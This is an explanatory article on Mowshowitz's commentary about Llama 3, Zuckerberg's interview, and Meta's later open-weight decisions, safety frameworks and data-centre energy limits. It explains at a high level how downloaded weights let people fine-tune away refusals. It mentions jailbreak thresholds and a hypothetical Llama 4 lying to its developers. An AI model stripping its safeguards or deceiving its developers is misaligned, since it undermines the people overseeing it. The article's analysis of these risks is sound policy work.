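# Zvi Mowshowitz on Llama 3 and Mark Zuckerberg's April 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel

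## The post, the interview and the Llama 3 models

Llama 3 is a family of large language models (programs that write text by predicting what comes next) from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta released the first two models on 18 April 2024, free for almost anyone to download. The same day, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast of long interviews, many about AI, published a 78-minute conversation with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive. On 22 April, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes very long commentaries on AI news, responded to the interview and the models in one post.

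Meta and Patel had coordinated the timing. In the transcript, published as *Mark Zuckerberg*, Patel's first question is about "the releases that will go out when this interview goes out". Mowshowitz saw this as a company telling its story directly, with a podcaster in the role the technology press used to have. His post begins with notes on the conversation and then assesses the models. He revised the notes after looking into the models, so they are not quite first impressions. He did not object to Meta giving away these two models, but he doubted the case for continuing to do so as the models grew more capable.

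### What a downloader can do

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. "8B" in a model's name means that it has eight billion of them. Running the trained model to get an answer is called inference. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training that changes how the model behaves, for instance by turning a text predictor into an assistant that answers some questions and refuses others.

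OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on servers they control, and customers of these closed models can only send requests and receive answers. Meta published its weights. If a closed model refuses to write a murder scene for a crime novelist, the novelist can do little more than reword the request. A novelist who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune the model on violent scenes until it stops refusing, run it offline, and keep it permanently. Meta would not know and could not take the copy back. People who want to do harm can use the same procedure.

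People can run these models with less memory than their full size requires by storing each weight less precisely. At two bytes per weight, the 8B model takes up about 16 gigabytes and the 70B model about 140. Simon Willison, an independent developer, has run a 70B model on an Apple M2 machine with 64 gigabytes of memory.

Meta calls the Llama 3 release "open source". In Interconnects' *Llama 3* (2024), an analysis published the day of the release, Nathan Lambert objected that a model isn't open source without its training data, which Meta kept private. "Open weights" is the more exact term.

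### The models

Each size came in two versions, matching the two stages of development that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) later described. Pretraining on an enormous body of text produces the base model. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, then teaches it to follow instructions. Meta labelled the resulting version "Instruct".

The 8B and 70B models keep largely to the design of their predecessor, Llama 2, and the big change was the training data. Meta (2024) reported using more than 15 trillion training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), all from publicly available sources. The dataset was seven times the size of Llama 2's and had four times as much code. The "Chinchilla" rule, which DeepMind researchers worked out in 2022, estimates how to divide a fixed training budget between a bigger model and more data. It suggests roughly 200 billion tokens for an 8B model, and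 Meta used about 75 times that. A larger model could have reached the same quality with less training, but a small model costs less to run, and Meta had a few billion users to serve. Zuckerberg told Patel that the 70B model was still learning when Meta stopped training it, partly to free the machines for work on Llama 4.

Both models had a context window of 8,192 tokens, so they could take in perhaps 6,000 English words at a time. This was double Llama 2's window, but Mowshowitz still called it small. Meta intended the models for English only, although a little over 5% of the training data was in other languages.

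A third model, with more than 400 billion parameters, was still in training, and Zuckerberg hoped to "roll out" it later in the year. Lambert pointed out at the time that Meta had not confirmed it would publish the weights. Meta published them on 23 July 2024 as Llama 3.1 405B, together with improved 8B and 70B models and a context window of 128,000 tokens. *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) described the 405B as the first open model at the frontier, the highest level of capability then available. The model would take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Meta halved the precision so that it would fit on a single server, which is still far more hardware than a hobbyist would have.

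### Meta's scores and the wait for users

Meta published a large set of benchmark results, of which these five are typical. They are percentages of correct answers for the instruction-tuned versions.

| Test | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 52.9 | 68.4 | 82.0 | 87.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 21.0 | 34.2 | 39.5 | 50.7 |
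| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 25.6 | 62.2 | 81.7 | 89.0 |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 57.5 | 79.6 | 93.0 | 96.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 11.6 | 30.0 | 50.4 | 73.8 |

The first three columns come from Meta's April model card and the last from the card for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, which used a slightly different set-up for MATH. The table makes the improvement over Llama 2 look bigger than it was, partly because the old chat version did so poorly. Llama 2 70B scored 69.7 on MMLU as a base model but only 52.9 after instruction tuning. Among base models, the new 8B trails the old 70B on ten of eleven tests, by three to twelve points. When Patel said in the interview that the 8B was better than the old 70B, Zuckerberg rightly corrected him to "nearly as good".

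Meta claimed that the 8B and 70B were the best open models of their size. DAIR.AI's summary, *Llama 3*, reports that the 8B beat Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 7B, and that the 70B was competitive with Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle model in Anthropic's range. Ragavan Srinivasan, the vice-president in charge of Llama, told Fortune (2024) that the unfinished 400B model was "trending to be on par" with some of the best closed models.

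Meta also tested the 70B model with human judges, using 1,800 prompts its staff wrote to cover 12 kinds of use, including coding, summarising, brainstorming, asking for advice and playing a character. Annotators compared its answers with those of Claude Sonnet, Mistral Medium and GPT-3.5, and preferred Llama 3 overall. Meta withheld the prompts from the teams building the model so that they could not tune it to the test, even by accident. That was a useful precaution, but Meta still chose the prompts and the competing models, and left out GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the strongest models of the day. Lambert found the margin over Claude Sonnet surprising, and recalled that Meta had reported similarly good results for Llama 2's chat model, which users then did not much like.

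Mowshowitz's rule was to look at benchmarks for context but never trust them, because developers can easily game them, deliberately or not. He thought the 8B model's numbers were "if anything suspiciously high". One of his reasons was that, with 15 trillion tokens of public text, the training data probably includes some test questions and their answers, and a model that has memorised an answer scores the same as one that can work it out. He did wonder how unfair this is if the model also memorises more of everything else. Meta's tables also give the 13B version of Llama 2 a GSM-8K score of 77.4 and the much larger 70B version 57.5, which looks more like a mistake than a real difference between the models.

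So he waited for people to use the models, and looked above all to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The day after the release, Virtualization Review (2024) reported that Llama 3 was in the Arena's top five. By 8 May the 70B model had been in more than 50,000 of these contests, which LMSYS, the Arena's organiser, analysed in *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024). Against each of five leading closed models, it won between 47.7% and 51.3% of the time. It won around 60% of contests on open-ended creative questions, but lost more often than it won on mathematics and coding. Its win rate also fell from the high fifties to the low forties as prompts got harder, as scored on seven criteria. Llama 3's answers were chattier and more cheerful than its rivals', and these traits were slightly more common in the contests it won.

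Users' votes were therefore a better guide than Meta's charts, though still an imperfect one. Mowshowitz had said that the Arena's rankings need adjusting for various factors. Zuckerberg later went further in a second interview with Patel, which Willison (2025) quotes. He called many benchmarks "quite easily gameable" and said his team had found it relatively easy to tune a version of Llama 4 to rank near the top of the Arena.

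In hindsight, the 70B was slightly weaker than the best models available at its release. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, and its *Llama 3-70B* page gives the model a score of 121, against 126 for both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The 70B ranked 5th of 50 models when it came out and 189th of 248 in 2026, when the best score was 173. The 405B did better. Meta called it competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Mowshowitz, in his follow-up post *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, thought it was probably the best open model of its size but not as good as either. The index falls between these two views. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page gives the 405B a score of 128, the same as GPT-4o and two points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 405B ranked 2nd of 67 at its release and 169th by 2026.

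### The licence

Anyone who downloads Llama 3 agrees to Meta's licence, which is mostly permissive. Users may copy, change and redistribute the model without paying, provided they avoid a list of prohibited uses, display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3", and begin the name of any derived model with "Llama 3". Two of the licence's terms mattered to the argument between Mowshowitz and Meta.

Under Section 2, a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release must request a licence, which Meta "may grant to you in its sole discretion". On the plain wording, a start-up that passes 700 million users after the release keeps its rights. Mowshowitz wrote that big companies have to pay. The text requires them only to request a licence, although Meta clearly wanted payment. Zuckerberg told Patel that he had in mind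 cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which he thought should share the revenue from reselling the model.

Clause 1(b)(v) of the license forbade licensees to use Llama 3 or its output "to improve any other large language model". A developer could fine-tune Llama 3, but could not generate a hundred thousand worked solutions with the 70B model and then train a different company's model on them. Mowshowitz worried that foreign firms would ignore this clause while American firms obeyed it.

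Meta dropped the clause three months later. Mitchell (2024) compared the two licences in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* and found the whole subsection gone. Meta instead extended the naming rule, so that models trained on Llama's outputs, as well as those built from its weights, had to have names beginning with "Llama". The user threshold stayed, and a version of it remains in Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*. Meta did not try a simpler licence until September 2026, when it released a 30B model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no user threshold or naming rule (Willison, 2026).

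### Mowshowitz's verdict on the interview

Mowshowitz called it "a great interview". He wrote that Zuckerberg mostly came across as a real person with his own perspective, and that Patel was not afraid to press him on open weights. But during one stretch, Zuckerberg's defense of open source sounded to Mowshowitz like "someone else's speech on a tape recorder", though at other moments Mowshowitz found him thoughtful on the subject.

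Mowshowitz complained that Patel had failed to get any details of how Zuckerberg thinks about catastrophic risk, what he would take as a sign of danger, or what Meta would do then. This is slightly overstated. Zuckerberg did tell Patel that he thought a sudden runaway in AI capability was unlikely because of physical constraints such as energy, and that he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company getting a far stronger AI than everyone else. But he never gave a threshold for danger. Near the end, Patel said he wished Meta had a written framework, as other laboratories did, naming the concrete findings that would stop a release. Zuckerberg called this "a fair point" and moved on to fraud and violence, which he expected to remain the practical harms for perhaps two more generations of models. Patel answered that a company of Meta's size could handle both kinds of risk, then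 changed the subject.

Mowshowitz called this dodging and thought Patel could have pushed harder. He guessed that Zuckerberg does not believe the dangerous capabilities will arrive, in which case there is little to write a policy about. He also wished the interview had covered what happens when everyone has the same unrestricted models and competes with them, and how Meta would moderate its own platforms against people using its own AI. Zuckerberg's other public remarks that week did not address these issues. News Arena's *No existential risks from current AI despite progress* (2024) reports him saying that current models, including Llama 3, pose no existential threat, and Mowshowitz agreed with him on that point.

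## Zuckerberg's reasons for open weights and the limits he set

Zuckerberg gave Patel four reasons for publishing weights. Outsiders would improve the models and so cut Meta's costs. Meta and other developers would not have to depend on a few companies with closed models. Widely shared AI would make computer systems harder to attack, and it would keep any one government or company from getting too far ahead. He also set two limits. Meta would withhold a model whose harmful behaviour it could not mitigate, and it might withhold one that had become the product itself.

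### What Meta stood to gain

The precedent for saving money was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta published the designs of its servers, network switches and data centres. The industry standardised on them, suppliers built to them, and prices fell as volumes rose. Zuckerberg told Patel that this had saved Meta billions of dollars. He expected Meta to spend tens of billions on AI, perhaps $100 billion or more over time. If outsiders found ways to run the models 10% more cheaply, Meta would save $10 billion on a $100 billion bill. The hypothetical future model that Patel asked him about giving away would cost the same amount.

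Releasing Llama saves Meta money only if outside improvements reach Meta and it gives up little in return. A company that finds a faster way to run Llama can keep the method to itself. Zuckerberg said that competing models already existed, so Meta wasn't surrendering "some kind of crazy advantage". Meta keeps Instagram's code private but publishes much of the infrastructure underneath, and he counted Llama as infrastructure. The comparison with Open Compute's servers is inexact, because those savings came from factories making more of the same hardware, while savings from Llama would have to come mostly from better software.

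Zuckerberg's argument about gatekeepers came from Meta's experience on phones. He complained that Apple and Google take a share of Meta's money, but he was more upset that Apple had blocked features Meta wanted to launch. He feared that a handful of companies with closed AI models would gain the same power over everyone else. As he said, Meta can protect itself by building its own model, though it could do that without publishing it. Publishing the model gives other developers an alternative if a closed company changes its terms. Meta benefits if enough of them choose open models to prevent any closed model from becoming the platform for the whole industry. Zuckerberg was betting that they would, partly because the companies with the biggest closed models offered few ways to fine-tune them.

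Zuckerberg knew that many investors found Meta's openness baffling and assumed it was a phase before the company made everything proprietary. He compared them to Romans before Augustus, who thought of peace only as a pause before the next attack.

### Why he thought openness was safer

Zuckerberg asked Patel to imagine a hacker who travels back a year or two, knowing the security holes found since, and can break into almost anything. A very capable AI might have the same advantage because it could find the holes itself. Open-source software has helped with ordinary security holes because many people test the code, and a fix can reach banks, hospitals and government offices as well as one company's customers. Zuckerberg wanted AI to spread in the same way, so that defenders everywhere would improve together. An attacker with a weaker AI would then succeed less often against a system protected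 by a stronger one.

This is a good argument for software if defenders have models as good as the attackers' and install the fixes in time. Patel asked what happens if biological weapons don't work like software. Scientists might understand a new virus within days and still need months to make and distribute a vaccine. Zuckerberg admitted he wasn't sure that everything works like software. He said developers could try to keep certain knowledge out of a model, and that a sufficiently bad actor "could be a risk" if nobody else had AI to balance them.

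Zuckerberg worried more about one untrustworthy actor getting far ahead, and he thought the best protection was a good open model that became the standard and perhaps the leader. He was more specific in a July 2024 open letter, which Time quoted. He wrote that governments and institutions with a lot of computing power could keep bad actors with less of it in check, provided that everyone "has access to similar generations of models".

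If one company pulls ahead commercially, a free model that is nearly as good limits that company's power, since customers and governments can use the free model instead. Open weights do much less to limit a hostile state that keeps its best system secret, because that state can download Llama too. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that the most authoritarian states would probably repurpose such models. Patel had similarly asked about a country with plenty of computing power, such as the United Arab Emirates, using Llama 4 to build something much smarter. Zuckerberg expected some of this, but thought that a model's architecture limits how much anyone can improve it before the next generation arrives, which is reassuring only if someone trustworthy builds that generation.

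### When he would keep a model closed

Zuckerberg told Patel, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do." He said Meta would hold a model back if its abilities changed qualitatively and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. Patel asked for an example of such a change, but Zuckerberg didn't give one. He said that any product can behave badly and that what matters is whether the company can mitigate the behaviour. He was thinking of Meta's social networks, where the company sorts harmful content into 18 or 19 categories and builds AI systems to detect it. States that interfere in elections invent a new technique whenever Meta blocks an old one, but he thought Meta was staying ahead of them.

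Meta runs its social networks, however, so it can see the posts, change its filters overnight and close accounts. It can do none of this to a model on someone else's computer. Patel gave the example of a future model that could look at someone's Petri dish, explain why a smallpox sample had failed to grow and suggest what to change. Meta could train the model to refuse, but anyone with the weights could train the refusal away. "That's true," Zuckerberg replied. He expected most people to use the model as released, and people acting in bad faith to try to remove the safeguards. He agreed that this was an issue, then turned to the dangers of concentrated AI.

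This concession makes his limit much stricter than he seems to have intended. If a determined person can remove the refusals, Meta has to judge an open model as though it would refuse nothing. The base versions of Llama 3 had no refusal training to remove in the first place. The decision then depends only on whether the model has the dangerous knowledge and, if it does, whether the rest of the world can cope. Zuckerberg never said how Meta would decide either point. When Patel asked about a Llama 4 that lied to its developers, Zuckerberg talked about hallucinations and people using models to spread misinformation. He did say that outside researchers' findings would help Meta judge, but those findings can inform only decisions about later models, because the model they studied is already on the internet.

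His other limit was commercial. Patel asked whether he would still give away the $10 billion model if it were totally safe and the evaluators had been able to fine-tune it. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said. But if the model became "more of the product itself", Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity, and the calculation would be "trickier". He didn't think Meta was in that position in 2024. From the outside, it can be hard to tell whether a company is withholding a model for profit or for safety.

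Meta's largest Llama 3 model, the 400B, was an early test of the safety limit. On the day of the interview, Meta (2024) wrote in *Our responsible approach to Meta AI and Meta Llama 3* that it would decide "when, whether, and how" to open the model after safety evaluations in the coming months. It did not specify what results the model would need, and hoped that the American and British safety institutes would help establish risk thresholds. Three months later, it published the weights. Fortune (2025) recalled that Zuckerberg, in his letter that July, called open source "necessary for a positive AI future".

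### The limits in writing

In February 2025 Meta produced its Frontier AI Framework, the kind of document Patel had asked for. It set out three levels of catastrophic risk, with a response to each. The response to the highest level, "critical", was "Stop", and the response to "high" was "Do not release".

Zuckerberg sounded more cautious about openness in a July 2025 letter on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was slow but undeniable. Fifteen months earlier he had told Patel that he didn't expect a sudden runaway. The Decoder took the letter as a sign that Meta no longer planned to release its most advanced models.

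In April 2026 Meta rewrote the framework as the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and, for the first time, loss of human control over AI. In its change log, Meta explains that "Stop" has become "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" has become "Deploy with mitigations". The company may now go ahead at either level once it has shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta also made the main test for the two upper levels stricter. In 2025 the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now it is whether the model could "substantially contribute" to one.

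The new version includes the numbers missing from the interview. For cyberattacks, testing starts with simple "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system to find hidden text. Meta rates a model's risk as moderate or lower if it succeeds less than 75% of the time in every category, with ten tries at each exercise. A model that does better counts as high risk until it has taken harder tests. It remains high risk if, for example, it can complete a realistic attack on a company-sized network without triggering standard alarms.

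Meta also deals with the smallpox problem directly. Before it publishes weights, it will assume that attackers can retrain the model, and its own evaluators will train the model in dangerous subjects to see how capable it can become. This improves on what Zuckerberg offered in 2024. The safeguards are less convincing. For biology, the main ones Meta describes are training the model to refuse and adding systems that block dangerous output. In one example, a model passes if it refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a bioweapons test, and at least 40% when testers use typical tricks to get round its refusals. Thresholds like these are somewhat useful for a closed model, but an open one would probably have to be safe enough before Meta added any safeguards.

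### Muse Spark and after

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, a day after the date on the new framework, and did not release the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models.

| Release | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Llama 3 8B and 70B | Open |
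| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Open |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| By August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at first, opened 15 October 2026 |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed at launch |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed at launch |

It's unclear which of Zuckerberg's limits, if either, kept Muse Spark closed, but the commercial explanation looks more likely. After the disappointing reception of Llama 4, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer, and offered recruits pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. *Life After Llama*, an analysis published by DeepLearning.AI, linked Muse Spark's strengths to Meta's plans for its own products, which suggests that the model was becoming the product.

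The safety results don't settle whether safety concerns kept Meta from publishing the original Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) reported a refusal rate of 98% on one bioweapons benchmark, but a high refusal rate is reassuring only while Meta controls the model. Meta's decision to open a later version six months afterwards is better evidence, because it means Meta can't have thought any safety objection to publishing the original was hard to overcome.

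Zuckerberg returned to open weights on 10 August in his essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He called balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. Balance of power was the last of the four reasons he gave Patel, and it is now central to his case. He also promised free versions for billions of people and an auction for customers who want to buy more computing power. Meta now planned to sell the use of its models on a large scale, which makes his earlier distinction between product and infrastructure harder to maintain.

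The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, which is small enough for people to run on their own machines. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 would follow in "the next few weeks". According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg also said that an independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them. Under the April framework, Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk could approve a model, so outside approval of the criteria would be a substantial change.

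Meta released the weights on 15 October, a little over nine weeks after the promise. It named the model Muse Spark Open, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the promised model. It has 816 billion parameters, twice as many as the largest Llama 3, but uses only 42 billion of them for each token. Two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can run it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven sets of software for running the model, several of them from outside Meta. Outsiders are therefore doing the kind of work that Zuckerberg hoped would cut Meta's costs, though this doesn't show how much Meta has saved.

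Meta gave the model additional safety training because the weights would be public. It also reported that the model met the release thresholds in its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, apparently a successor to the April document. But Zuckerberg had conceded that people would strip out safety training, and the same announcement directs developers to tools for training the model further. If Meta kept to its April rules, its evaluators did this kind of retraining themselves and still found the risk acceptable. Meta published detailed results with the weights but left the full evaluation report for later.

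By then Meta had stronger models. It had released Muse Spark 1.3 in September and would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Muse Wonder followed on 12 October, three days before Muse Spark Open. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), customers could use the model through Meta's API and its coding product. A stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, was available to subscribers to the coding product. Meta again did not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

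The investors who expected Meta to go proprietary were half right. Meta released the weights of its best model in 2024, but in October 2026 it sold access to its best model and released the weights of one two releases older. That gap may still fit the "similar generations" in Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, and selling access first is a sensible way to earn money from a model before opening it. But he had told Patel that open AI should become the standard and perhaps the leader, and Meta can't bring that about while it keeps its best model closed.

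## Energy and compute as limits on AI progress

Zuckerberg expected electricity to limit both open and closed models. He told Patel that for a few years even companies with plenty of money couldn't get enough GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. By April 2024 that shortage was easing, and companies were preparing to spend enormous sums on data centres. He thought they would run short of power before the spending stopped being worthwhile. Meta would probably have built bigger clusters if it could have got the energy.

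Zuckerberg told Patel that many data centres drew 50 or 100 megawatts (MW), and a big one perhaps 150. Nobody had yet built one that drew a gigawatt (GW), which is 1,000 MW, or about the output of a large nuclear reactor. He thought this was only a matter of time, "but it's not going to be next year". New power plants need permits and transmission lines have to cross other people's land, so these projects take many years. Patel asked whether a trillion dollars would solve the problem, and Zuckerberg replied that the constraint was time.

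Zuckerberg also thought these limits made a sudden runaway in AI capability unlikely. Patel suggested a slower route, in which models repeatedly write better training data for their successors over months or years. Zuckerberg agreed that this could work up to a point, but he thought a model's architecture and the chips and energy available to run it would still limit its capability.

### What Llama 3 consumed

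Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run performs. For models like Llama 3, it is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Training takes roughly two operations per parameter to predict each token and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. For the 8B model, this gives 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the 405B model, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens by the same formula.

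Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, made a second estimate from GPU time. Meta's model card, which Nous Research reproduces, lists 1.3 million GPU-hours for the 8B model and 6.4 million for the 70B, on Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta's later card lists 30.84 million for the 405B. Lockwood's *Llama 3.1* gives speeds of 380 to 430 trillion operations per second per GPU for the big training runs. The table assumes 400 trillion operations per second and 700 watts per GPU.

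| Model | FLOP from parameters and tokens | FLOP from GPU-hours | Electricity for the GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 GWh |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 GWh |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 21.6 GWh |

The two estimates differ by a factor of 2.6 for the smallest model and only 1.2 for the largest. This is most likely because the chips ran well below 400 trillion operations per second when training the smaller models, so the first column is probably more accurate. Mowshowitz treated Karpathy's estimates as a range. He also thought of compute as potential strength, since many companies had used a lot of it and produced a poor model.

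A 1 GW power plant produces the 70B model's 4.5 gigawatt-hours in four and a half hours. That figure covers only the GPUs, not cooling, networking or the rest of each server. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the GPUs' share of an AI data centre's power at about 40%. At that share, the total would be around 11 hours of the plant's output for the 70B and a little over two days for the 405B.

These are small amounts of energy, but it is difficult to get enough power to one place at one time. The largest set-up Lockwood lists has 16,384 GPUs, which would draw perhaps 29 MW in total and finish training the 405B model in about eleven weeks. Many data centres could supply that much power in 2024. A run with ten times the compute, on the same chips and in the same time, would need 290 MW, about twice the power of what Zuckerberg called a big site.

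Running a finished model also takes power, which is why Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 75 times the data recommended by the Chinchilla rule, about 25 tokens per parameter for a model of this size. If the same ratio holds for larger models, the best use of the 8B's training compute would have been a model with about 69 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 trillion tokens. Llama 2 70B was close to that, with 1.8 trillion tokens. Meta spent about the same compute on both models and got nearly the same ability from each, though better data must explain part of the 8B's success.

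Llama 3 8B takes far less compute to run than Llama 2 70B. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 8B needs 16 billion operations and the 70B needs 140 billion. After about 5.8 trillion tokens, the difference equals all the compute used to train the 8B. If a hundred million people each received 1,000 tokens a day, Meta would reach that total in two months. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta probably used more of its compute for inference, relative to training, than most AI companies did, because it served so many people.

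### The first gigawatt sites

By November 2026 the largest AI data centre had reached a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW, SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. These figures cover only the computing hardware, and cooling typically adds 20 to 40%. They are estimates, and about one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

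Zuckerberg was probably right that nobody would build a one-gigawatt data center in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which would put it at about half a gigawatt at the end of 2025.

Meta's biggest site, Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio, was a conventional data centre handling web traffic two years ago. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings, some of them quick to erect, joined into one machine by miles of fibre. Meta trained Muse Wonder on the first phase and plans to expand the site to about a million GPUs. Epoch AI ranked Prometheus as the world's largest site by computing capacity in late February 2026 and again in late May.

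Prometheus has probably grown more slowly than expected. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reported a projection that it would exceed 1,360 MW by late 2026. It wasn't in the top three that November, so its hardware can't have had more than about 824 MW, or roughly 1,150 MW with a generous allowance for cooling.

Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*, reports that the budget for Meta's Louisiana site rose from $10 billion to $50 billion. Epoch AI projects that the site, which Meta calls Hyperion, will have 1,632 MW of computing hardware in 2028. Collins (2026), in *Meta announces its first data center in Canada*, reports that a 1 GW site in Alberta will cost about $9 billion and take two to three years to build.

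Power did become a problem before money ran out. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend roughly $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of the country's GDP. Rabobank finds that connecting a data centre to the grid takes 36 to 84 months, compared with 12 to 24 months to build one.

Companies have avoided much of this delay by generating electricity on site. Rabobank counts over 130 GW of such projects proposed in the United States, with gas making up more than 80%. SemiAnalysis reports that Meta and Anthropic have each signed deals for 300 to 500 MW with Enchanted Rock, whose gas generators produce half a megawatt each, so each deal requires 600 to 1,000 generators. The largest AI sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers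 Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) explains that the shortages are mostly regional, so a developer can sometimes build elsewhere.

Zuckerberg correctly identified energy as the bottleneck, and his "many years of lead time" still fairly describes the grid, but AI companies haven't had to wait that long. He had also told Patel that the bottlenecks might be overcome quickly because so much effort was going into AI.

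### Progress without more power

His argument against a runaway is weaker, because AI can improve a great deal without new data centres. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs about a sixth of the compute to match a model from the year before.

The next table applies that rate to the 405B, assuming that the rate stays constant and holds for this kind of model, that the developer has the latest methods and equally good data, and that the chips are still H100s.

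| Date | Compute to match the 405B | Electricity for the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 21.6 GWh |
| July 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.6 GWh |
| July 2026 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.6 GWh |
| July 2027 | 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.1 GWh |

After one year, matching the 405B takes only as much compute as Meta used to train the 70B, and after a little over two years, only as much as it used for the 8B. Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, matching the 405B in July 2026 would take 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a ninth of the original compute. Newer chips reduce the electricity needed further, since their energy efficiency improves by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI.

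Anthropic's recent models support this picture. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure is less than 2.7 times the compute used to train the 405B, which 168 other models had overtaken by 2026. At the speeds in Lockwood's table, about 32,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. They would need around 56 MW, the power of a data centre that Zuckerberg would have considered ordinary in 2024.

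If AI systems began to find better algorithms much faster than people do, the improved models could run on existing machines without waiting for new power plants. The remaining physical limit would be the compute that researchers, human or artificial, need to test their ideas. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The likelihood of a runaway therefore depends heavily on how many experiments each discovery takes, which Zuckerberg and Patel didn't discuss. There has been no overnight jump so far, as Zuckerberg predicted, but people who worry about one mostly expect it after AI has taken over much of the research.

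### Scarce energy as a means of control

Mowshowitz called Zuckerberg's view of energy "an interesting theory" and saw advantages if it proved true. He thought it would make one of the three policies he considered, stopping dangerous models before release, more practical than he had assumed. He didn't explain why, but the reason is presumably that a government can watch a few enormous sites more easily than thousands of small ones. Gigawatt data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch AI tracks them using satellite images, permits and company announcements.

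It also says that sites under 100 MW are harder to find. The set-ups described above for the 405B (about 29 MW) and for a run of 10²⁶ operations (about 56 MW) are both below that threshold. A developer could also split a large run among several sites. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

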